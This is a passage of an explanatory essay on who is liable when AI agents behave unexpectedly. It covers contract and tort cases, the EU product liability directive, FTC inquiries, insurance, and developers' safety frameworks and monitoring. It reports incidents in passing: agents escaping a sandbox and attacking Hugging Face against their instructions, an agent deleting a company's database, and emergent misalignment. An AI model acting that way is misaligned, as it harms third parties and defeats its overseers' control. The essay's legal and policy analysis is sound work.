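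The majority also held that the customers' mistake did not invalidate the contracts, because it was about how the exchange would work and not about a term of the contracts. Their accounts had accepted the contracts at the best price available. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades because he thought an honest and reasonable trader who learned about them would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

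The dissent is more convincing on the central point. People use trading programs to avoid approving each trade, so a court that asks what a programmer such as Boonen had in mind beforehand will nearly always find that he was not thinking about the disputed trade. The majority does have a good reply about certainty, which is that other traders rely on completed trades, and an exchange that can undo a deal because the price looks absurd may be tempted to undo its own bad deals. Quoine had also caused the problem and had promised not to reverse trades.

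### The UN's rule on unexpected actions

In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It then makes an exception for surprises. The other party cannot rely on an action if, in all the circumstances:

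- the party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

In the Quoine trades, the surprising actions were the purchases at 10 bitcoin, which Quoine's software made on the customers' behalf. The customers could expect the exchange to close their positions if their loans went bad, perhaps at a poor price, but they could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. The first condition is therefore probably met, although B2C2 could argue that anyone who lets an exchange buy at the best available price accepts the risk of an empty market.

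The Model Law departs most from the Singapore majority in its second condition, which B2C2 could meet without actually knowing that its customers did not expect the trades. It is enough that B2C2 could reasonably be expected to have known. A trader that asks for 250 times the market price should realise that a buyer who pays it probably did not expect to. The customers would therefore have a good chance of undoing the trades.

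The outcome could depend on whether a court considers what B2C2 should have known at the moment of the trade or when it tried to keep the bitcoin. B2C2 had seen the price by the time it tried to keep the bitcoin, but it can say that the trade itself took an instant and nobody was watching. Judging B2C2 at the moment of the trade would bring back much of the difficulty that the rule should remove.

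This exception applies only when the other side should have noticed the mistake, so whoever uses an agent bears the loss from its ordinary surprises. For example, if a shop's agent misreads the discount policy and offers a £500 camera for £450, the customer has no reason to suspect a mistake and the shop must honour the price. If the agent offers the camera for £5, the customer should suspect a mistake, and the exception protects the shop.

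### When a chatbot speaks for a company

Many disputes can be decided without asking what anyone knew or intended. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

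The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. Moffatt did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada knew what the chatbot had told him. The airline was responsible for the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision is persuasive but does not bind other courts, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal.

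In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Treating the summaries as Google's own statements matters because European law protects companies that host other people's content until they know it is illegal, but does not protect them for what they publish themselves.

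Schneier supports the result because Google would answer for the errors if human writers had produced the summaries, and a more lenient rule for AI would reward companies for replacing people with less reliable software. He estimates that an error rate of about 10%, across more than five trillion searches a year, means 16,000 wrong summaries a second, though the true figure is lower because not every search produces a summary. The main objection to the ruling is that no amount of checking could remove every false statement at that scale. A company might have to withdraw a service that is useful most of the time, and Schneier accepts that liability could make many uses of agents uneconomic.

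The ruling also concerned Google's own service. It is less clear who should be liable when a small business uses another company's chatbot and neither company knew about the false statement. The small business chose to offer the chatbot to its customers, which is a good reason to hold it liable to them first. It could then try to recover the money from its supplier.

### The Federal Trade Commission

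At a Reuters event in September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), applied a similar view to agents. He objected to language that makes agents sound like people, because companies can use it to avoid liability. He argued that if a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest statement by an administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

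The comparison with tools is weakest for the cases that prompted it, because OpenAI's agents did something their instructions prohibited, whereas a hammer does what its user makes it do. To support his position, Ferguson also has to argue that a company chose to run a tool it could not fully control. He came closer to this when he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks.

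Section 5 of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission's main statute, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and does not usually require intent. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer could therefore break the law by promising secure testing that it did not provide, even if it sincerely believed the promise.

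Ferguson himself made one of the better arguments for restraint. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency had not shown substantial injury, and that punishing the maker of a general tool for what customers might do with it would discourage innovation. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr at the end of 2025. The two positions are compatible, since Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, while OpenAI ran its own agents and a real company was harmed. But the agency would still have to show injury to consumers, and the immediate victim was a business.

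His remarks are also not a rule, and they do not settle which company is legally responsible when one company builds an agent, a second adapts it and a third deploys it.

The FTC's inquiry is at an early stage. On 30 September a senior official said it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Milwaukee Sun, *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency also plans to question executives and send demands to outside organisations. By early December there was no public report of a complaint or settlement.

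The marketing documents may matter as much as the technical ones. A record of a sandbox failure shows that something went wrong, but a deception case also needs a claim that misled people. OpenAI says it will cooperate, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Whose mind should count?

Courts could examine what the programmer knew or intended, attribute the agent's act to the firm, or replace intent with an objective standard. The first approach worked in the Singapore case *Quoine* because B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had typed in the price. Suppose B2C2 had instead trained an agent by reward, and the agent had learned to quote a price of 10 bitcoin whenever data ran short. Nobody would have chosen that price, so examining the programmer's knowledge and intent would reveal nothing relevant, and a firm that understood its agent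 less would face less legal risk. The trial judge expressly left such programs for a later case.

Attributing the act to the firm avoids that problem where, as in *Moffatt*, the law requires only an act and a lack of care, but it does not supply an intention where the law requires one. A court could try to infer intention from the agent's written reasoning. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, which would be damning evidence if an employee had written it. But written reasoning can be an unreliable account of why a model acted, and a developer could avoid liability under a rule that relied on it by building agents that write less down.

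An objective standard, such as the one Ayres and Balkin propose, suits contracts and compensation, where the aim is to decide who bears a loss. Such a standard can still take account of surprise. Under the Model Law, for example, the test is what each side could reasonably have expected.

Criminal cases are harder, because a conviction condemns a person and can send them to prison. Krook worries about agents that hire people online to do physical jobs. If an agent pays a courier to deliver stolen goods, the courier may know nothing, the user may have asked for something legal, and the agent cannot be guilty. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for some harms to the public. He would reserve intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. This would allow convictions where no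 one intended a crime, but it could also convict a courier who had no good reason to open the parcel.

A narrower offence would punish someone who recklessly runs an agent capable of serious attacks without adequate containment. Prosecutors would have to prove what a human knew about the danger when they started the agent, but not that anyone wanted the attack. Anthropic's staff would probably have a defence for tests they wrongly believed had no internet connection. OpenAI's July restart would be a harder case, and might depend on whether prosecutors could combine what the responders knew with what the managers decided.

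Such an offence would also affect what companies write down. Cohen and colleagues advise them to record each decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because this can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The same record could also prove that the company knew about the risk. If a company can avoid conviction by not assessing the risk, the offence will discourage companies from doing so unless another law requires the assessment.

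## Should the maker pay even when no one was careless?

A company may escape a criminal charge if it avoids assessing a risk, and should win a negligence case if it takes reasonable care. Neither ignorance nor care would protect it under a rule that made it pay for harm its product does. Something close to that rule has applied to European makers of physical goods since 1985, and a new version that clearly covers software as well applies from 9 December 2026.

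### The European directive

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive treats software as a product, whether customers run it on a device or use it over the internet, and treats a company that develops an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

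The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to its consolidated text, which includes a May 2026 correction of the start date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an older agent that keeps learning may later come under the new ones. The directive's preamble treats a product that learning has substantially modified as if its maker had released it on the day of the change. Unless other safety rules define the term, a modification is substantial if it increases the danger and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment. A maker's failure to foresee a change can therefore help bring an older agent under the new rules.

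A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale when judging this. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm the product's behaviour causes. No other law discussed so far addresses the case of the designers in Calo's garage story so directly. But a preamble only guides how courts interpret the rules, and the claimant must still establish a defect. For example, a medical agent that misses a tumour no doctor could have seen has done harm but is not necessarily defective.

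Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe either. Under the preamble, a maker can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a notice that an agent may behave unexpectedly would give the maker little protection.

Proving a defect in a neural network could be too hard for most families, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as in the preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes.

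Another presumption, the most important one for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the damage, and need not explain how the system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### The garage car in a European court

Suppose Calo's hybrid car goes on sale in Europe in 2027 and the relatives of the dead family sue. The directive covers deaths, and the public is surely entitled to expect that a parked car will not start its engine in a closed garage at night. The relatives would call this an obvious malfunction. The company might reply that the software saved fuel, exactly as its designers asked. If that reply worked, the relatives could still argue that the software was too complex for them to prove a defect fully, and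 point to the carbon monoxide as evidence that a defect was likely.

The company would next argue that the car was safe when it left the factory and learned its habit a month later. The directive allows this defence for ordinary products, but not when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates to a car has that control.

The only remaining defence is the development-risk defence, under which the company escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective and refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it does not matter that the designers never imagined the danger. People have known for generations that exhaust fumes kill in closed garages, and engineers could have simulated a night in a closed garage. The company would therefore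 probably lose.

The company could try describing the defect as behaviour this particular car had learned, which perhaps no test would have revealed. The two sides in a negligence case also argue over how to describe the problem, but there the claimant has to prove that the harm was foreseeable, whereas here the company has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) suggests how strict courts might be. The High Court in London applied the 1985 rules to claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag.

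On that reasoning, a developer that knows its agents sometimes delete files could not use the defence merely because it could not tell which agent would do so next. The comparison weakens as the known risk becomes vaguer. Knowing that AI systems sometimes misbehave does not identify a specific danger in the way that knowing some bags of blood carry hepatitis C does.

The defence fits the model trained on insecure code in 2024 much better, because nobody had yet reported emergent misalignment. But a claimant could still argue that anyone with access to a model could have run the experiment that revealed it. The directive does not make clear whether a defect counts as discoverable if the method for finding it existed but nobody had thought to use it that way.

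A developer may also lose the defence after release. The directive refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" while the manufacturer kept control, although one passage of the preamble mentions only the period of control. If courts follow that passage, a developer that could still update its model after researchers reported the effect in early 2025 would have to keep up with their findings.

Member states can also remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that deny it, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules, or deny it for particular categories of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. A country worried about self-learning household robots could therefore make their manufacturers pay even for defects nobody could have found.

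### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies such as Hugging Face or PocketOS, can claim compensation. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction of private data.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, even for a consumer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. This is a large omission for agents that shop, trade and pay bills. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with the position of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

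The directive also offers little to anyone harmed during a test. A manufacturer has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists responsibility for harm during testing among the questions driving renewed calls for European legislation. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

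European lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president are divided. A Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The directive already covers exploding chargers and AI products that cause similar harm, so supporters of a new law have to make the harder case for covering lost money, damaged businesses and accidents in laboratories.

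### Design defects and the Tesla verdict

American product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. If a product departs from its intended design, the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. When the complaint concerns the design itself, many courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This reasoning looks much like negligence, because the claimant must show that the risk was foreseeable. Other courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

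Calo's family could probably satisfy either test, because the danger is familiar and a rule against starting the engine in an enclosed space would be a cheap alternative design. The European and American rules would differ more over a new kind of harm. An American claimant might have to prove that the risk was foreseeable, whereas a European manufacturer would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable to avoid liability.

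Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare the claimant having to propose a better design for a neural network. The classification works well if the developer meant to use accurate data but a batch was mislabelled, because the product then departs from its intended design. It works less well if the developer used the data it had chosen and the choice was poor.

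The best-known recent verdict on vehicle automation is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

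In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The case is a poor guide to liability for unexpected behaviour, because Autopilot did not behave in a new way. The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads unsuited to it, did too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated what it could do. These claims concern human choices about design and marketing. Punitive damages also make up more than 80% of what Tesla was ordered to pay, and Florida law allows them only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. The verdict does show that a jury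 may make a manufacturer pay a large sum even when it assigns more of the blame to a distracted driver.

### Four ways to widen liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced, unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Others compare an AI agent to a wild animal, whose keeper pays for the injuries it causes even if the cage was sound. In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) prefers the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would create a new liability for developers.

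| Approach | Who pays | For what | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries on the activity, usually the developer | Physical harm of the kind that makes the activity dangerous | That the activity qualifies and caused the harm |
| Wild animal | Whoever keeps the agent | Physical harm from its dangerous nature | That the defendant kept it and it caused the harm |
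| Vicarious liability | The deployer | Wrongful harm the agent does in the course of its work | That the agent behaved in a way the law would call wrongful, and did so while doing the deployer's work |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer | Unintended actions by its models against third parties | That the model took such an action; the final wording will decide whether fault matters too |

American courts usually call an activity abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Booking a hotel through an agent meets neither condition. Running thousands of persistent hacking agents without safety filters is uncommon, but the July attack did no physical harm. Hugging Face would therefore need a court or legislature to extend the rule to other kinds of harm.

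The farmer whose mink were frightened by blasting lost his case in 1954 because strict liability covered only the harms that make blasting dangerous, such as flying rock. A developer could similarly argue that any strange accident falls outside the harms that make its system dangerous. Weil would ask only whether the general risk was foreseeable, which leaves less room for that argument than Abungu's proposal does.

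Huberman rejects the comparisons with explosives and wild animals. He argues that using autonomous machines is not exceptionally dangerous, and that driverless cars, for instance, will probably be safer than human drivers. His argument is persuasive for cars but much less so for an agent that a developer has trained to break into computers.

The law on domestic animals may suit AI agents better than the law on wild animals. In many American states, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite only if the owner already knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous. A similar rule would judge a new agent by ordinary negligence until it showed a dangerous habit. After that, its developer would pay for any harm from a repetition, however good the new precautions were. OpenAI's July restart would fall under such a rule, since its agents had already broken out of their sandbox.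 The rule would have to cover habits the developer had reason to know about, because a developer could otherwise avoid liability by not investigating. Courts would also have to decide whether a retrained model counts as the same agent.

Huberman proposes that the law recognise machines as agents of their deployers without making them legal persons. A deployer would pay only for the machine's wrongs, just as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs but not for every accident the employee is involved in. For example, the deployer of a surgical robot would not pay for a death that no competent surgeon could have prevented.

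The harm must also happen in the course of the machine's work, and forbidding the harmful conduct may not take it outside that work. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a company had forbidden its drivers to race rival buses or get in their way. A driver pulled across a rival bus and overturned it, and the company had to pay because he was doing its work, though in a forbidden manner. Similarly, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the course of their assigned task, using a method they had been told not to use.

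Calo's car shows a difficulty with making deployers pay. The obvious deployer is the family that owns the car, but the family members are also the victims. If an overnight guest had died instead, the guest's relatives might have a claim against the family but not against the company whose software ran the engine. A court could avoid this by treating the carmaker as the deployer, on the ground that it kept control of the software.

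The SAFE AI Act would put liability on the developer from the start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues describe a clause that would make developers liable for "unintended actions" that their models take against third parties. A developer that denied intending the action would therefore help prove the claim against it. Hugging Face seems to be the kind of third party the drafters have in mind. PocketOS might not qualify, because its own agent deleted its data.

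The word "unintended" will need a careful definition, because almost every software error is unintended, including errors in products that nobody thinks need a special rule. The bill has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate CLAIM Act in October, which would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

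### The effect on care and on the amount of activity

Economists compare liability rules by how companies would behave under each one. Suppose a company can use an agent for 4,000 jobs. Without human monitoring, the average job causes £10 of harm to outsiders. Monitoring costs £2 a job and cuts the average harm to £4.

Under negligence, reasonable care means monitoring, because £2 of monitoring prevents £6 of harm. A company that monitors pays nothing for the harm that remains, so each job costs it £2. Under strict liability, the company also pays £4 in compensation for each monitored job, which brings its cost to £6. An unmonitored job would cost it £10, so the company monitors under both rules.

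But it does not run the same number of jobs. Suppose the jobs vary in value as follows.

| Number of jobs | Value of each job | Cost of each job, including harm | Run under negligence? | Run under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £12 | £6 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | £8 | £6 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | £5 | £6 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | £3 | £6 | Yes | No |

The last 2,000 jobs do more harm than good, but under negligence the company still runs them because other people bear the harm. The net benefit to society is £4,000 under negligence and £8,000 under strict liability.

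A company that cannot foresee a particular accident may still know how often its agents cause accidents, and it can run fewer agents. This partly answers Keating and Esper's objection that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. The answer fails when the company has no idea of the rate, as with a kind of harm that has never happened.

Strict liability also fails when the company cannot pay. Suppose a start-up with assets of $100 million runs a 1% risk each year of causing a loss of $1 billion. It could cut the risk to 0.2% by spending $5 million a year. The precaution is worth buying, since it reduces the expected annual loss by 0.8% of $1 billion, or $8 million.

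The start-up can lose no more than its $100 million, so under strict liability the precaution saves it only 0.8% of that, or $800,000. It will not spend $5 million for that. A negligence rule gives it little more incentive. Taking the precaution would then free it from liability altogether, but that is worth only 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a year.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million a year without the precaution and $2 million with it, so the start-up would spend $5 million on the precaution to save $8 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up has taken the precaution and knows roughly what the risks are.

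Weil favours compulsory insurance and also proposes extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the start-up has a 10% chance each year of a minor incident with the same causes, costing $10 million. Adding $90 million to the award would raise its expected yearly costs by $9 million. This equals the part of the larger risk that it would otherwise escape (1% of $900 million). However, a court would have to guess how close a minor incident came to disaster. American courts also reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct, and the start-up may have done nothing wrong.

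### Innovation, deployers and unidentified agents

Critics of strict liability usually object that it would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. On this view, a developer whose AI system does more good than harm can pay the compensation and still make a profit.

The reply assumes that the developer is paid for the good its system does. Herbosch identifies benefits to other people as one of the few ways AI strains ordinary liability law. In the earlier example, suppose each £5 job also gives the public £2 of benefit, perhaps because the agent finds security flaws in free software. The job is then worth £7 and costs £6, but a company facing strict liability will drop it because it receives only £5. A government could prevent this loss by paying for the public benefit, which seems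 fairer than leaving the people the agent injures to pay for it.

Another objection is that developers would pay for choices made by deployers. Suppose an accounting firm lets an agent delete files it only needs to read. The firm could prevent accidental deletions by spending a minute changing the agent's permissions, but it has less reason to do so if the developer always pays.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, places unusually broad responsibility on developers. It exempts deployers, distributors and users, and it cancels contracts that require others to cover a frontier developer's liability. For five years, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or alter it, would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version.

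The contract rule makes sense because a powerful developer could otherwise shift its liability to a small customer that cannot pay. The exemption is easier to accept because the bill leaves negligence law in place, so a careless deployer could still face an ordinary claim. The rule on published weights is harsher, since the developer cannot supervise or withdraw later versions. Its defenders can answer that the developer knew this when it released the weights. Even this bill limits liability to foreseeable harm, so a developer could still argue that nobody could have expected the disaster.

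The European directive spreads liability more widely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can seek a share from the others. A business counts as a manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own name or substantially modifies one. Using an agent badly does not make a business a manufacturer, and its victims must rely on national law.

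None of this helps a victim who cannot tell which company's agent did the damage. In the July attack every agent belonged to OpenAI, so it hardly matters which one ran a given command. But suppose agents from three companies trade with one another, prices collapse, and a pension fund loses money. Each company may truthfully say that its agent would have done no harm on its own.

Courts have dealt with simpler versions of this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. The companion could not prove who had fired it, so the court made both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. Judges could extend that rule to agents if they knew which companies' agents were present. The rule would be unfair to a company whose agent had behaved perfectly but whose records were too poor to prove it, though it would also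 give companies a good reason to keep records.

### Losses that insurers cannot price

Many of these proposals assume that somebody will sell the insurance. Insurers can cover individually unpredictable events, such as house fires, because they can estimate the average cost from past claims and because few houses burn at the same time. New AI agents have a short claims history, and thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one flaw could lead to many claims at once.

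Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a £1 million claim. It should expect about 10 claims a year, costing £10 million. If the businesses fail independently, the total will rarely be more than double that. If they all use one model, and a single fault would trigger all their claims at once, the average cost is still £10 million a year, but it comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £10 billion. The insurer would have to save £10 million a year for a thousand years to cover that loss.

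Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, began offering optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. For certain professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

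The narrower clauses will probably produce disputes of their own. Verisk's wording applies to systems that learn from data and create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The fuel-saving software in Calo's car creates no such content, so a policy with that clause might still cover the deaths in the garage. But an agent that deletes a database does so by writing a command, which is code. The insurer could argue that the loss arose from generated content, and the business could respond that the cause was giving the agent the wrong permissions.

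Other insurers see a market, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. This suits a chatbot whose error rate rises, because the insurer can measure the rate beforehand, but it is less suited to behaviour that nobody has tested for.

If insurance were compulsory and no insurer would sell it, developers would have to stop work or operate illegally. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy a set amount of private insurance, a shared industry fund covers further losses, and the law caps total liability. A similar arrangement could make AI developers insurable, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap. Those losses would come from the largest disasters, which worry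 supporters of strict liability most.

The European directive does not require manufacturers to carry liability insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, a member state may choose to compensate the victim through a special scheme, preferably without public money. The Commission must report on whether product liability insurance is available, and its first report is due by December 2030.

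## What can developers do about behaviour they cannot list in advance?

Insurance and compensation pay for harm after it has happened, and the money may run out after a large enough disaster. Developers can try to prevent harm in two broad ways. They can list the dangers they know about, test each model for them, and add safeguards when a model comes too close to posing one. They can also limit how much damage an agent could do, however it behaves. The leading developers do both, but their published safety frameworks rely mainly on lists, which are least useful against behaviour nobody has thought of.

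### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company sets "critical capability levels". Staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The current version, 3.1, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and adds lower levels for some less severe risks.

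1. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it tests how close the model comes to each level.
2. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, staff assess it more closely and draw up a response plan.
3. If the model reaches the critical level itself, Google normally has to protect its weights more strongly and add safeguards, such as monitoring, to the released product. It also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

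The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be larger than the progress models make between tests. Suppose the critical level is a score of 60 on a hacking test, the alert threshold is 40, and Google tests every three months. If a model scores just below 40 and scores rise by 5 points a month, its successor will score about 55 at the next test, which is still below the critical level. If scores rise by 8 points a month, the successor will score about 64, which is above it. Google says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the gap too small.

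OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly tracks three areas of dangerous ability, and OpenAI's model Astra shows how a threshold can work under uncertainty. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the level, because with the right tools the model could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been monitoring all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, the model would have gone unmonitored for more than three weeks.

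GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy set thresholds, required particular safeguards at each level, and committed the company to pausing development if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, gives much of its space to risk reports and their review by outsiders. A risk report can discuss a danger before anyone has defined a threshold for it, but publishing a report does not itself make a model safer.

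### Dangers that are on no list

If a model reaches none of Google's levels, Google treats its severe risks as acceptable and can go on developing and releasing it. Google reasons that such a model lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This holds only if Google's list of foreseeable paths to harm is complete. Google says it keeps looking for new areas of risk, but a model that was dangerous in a way not on the list would pass.

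The lists cover more than they may seem to, because they describe abilities rather than particular behaviours. A threshold for hacking ability covers both a model that attacks on a criminal's orders and one that attacks to find out how a test is scored. Even without predicting the agents' message board, a developer could see that a model trained to be persistent and good at hacking was dangerous, and cybersecurity was already on OpenAI's list in July 2026.

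In July, the link between the list and the safeguards failed. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin, the company was not monitoring the research model that led the attack because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The frameworks also concentrate on released products. When a model reaches Google's level for cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards on its use only for external release, although the levels for AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases.

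These frameworks do not cover smaller losses. If an agent deletes one company's database, the damage is far below a threshold for severe harm, so the company has to rely on other protections.

The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement, with little external accountability. This matters most for dangers nobody has listed, because outsiders have little chance to notice what is missing when the same company writes the list, runs the tests and interprets the results.

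### Limiting the damage

Developers can give an agent only the permissions its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. The designers of Calo's hybrid car tried to imagine what it might do wrong. If they had instead listed the few things the software was allowed to do by itself, and left starting the engine without a driver off that list, the family would have survived even if nobody at the company had thought about carbon monoxide.

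Some tasks require dangerous permissions, so it also helps if people can undo what an agent does. A company can keep deleted files for a month, hold payments for a day and save the previous version of a program. It can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. Approval works best when requests are rare. Checking 200 requests a day at 30 seconds each would take an engineer 100 minutes, and the engineer would probably stop reading them carefully. If only four of the actions are irreversible, checking just those takes two minutes.

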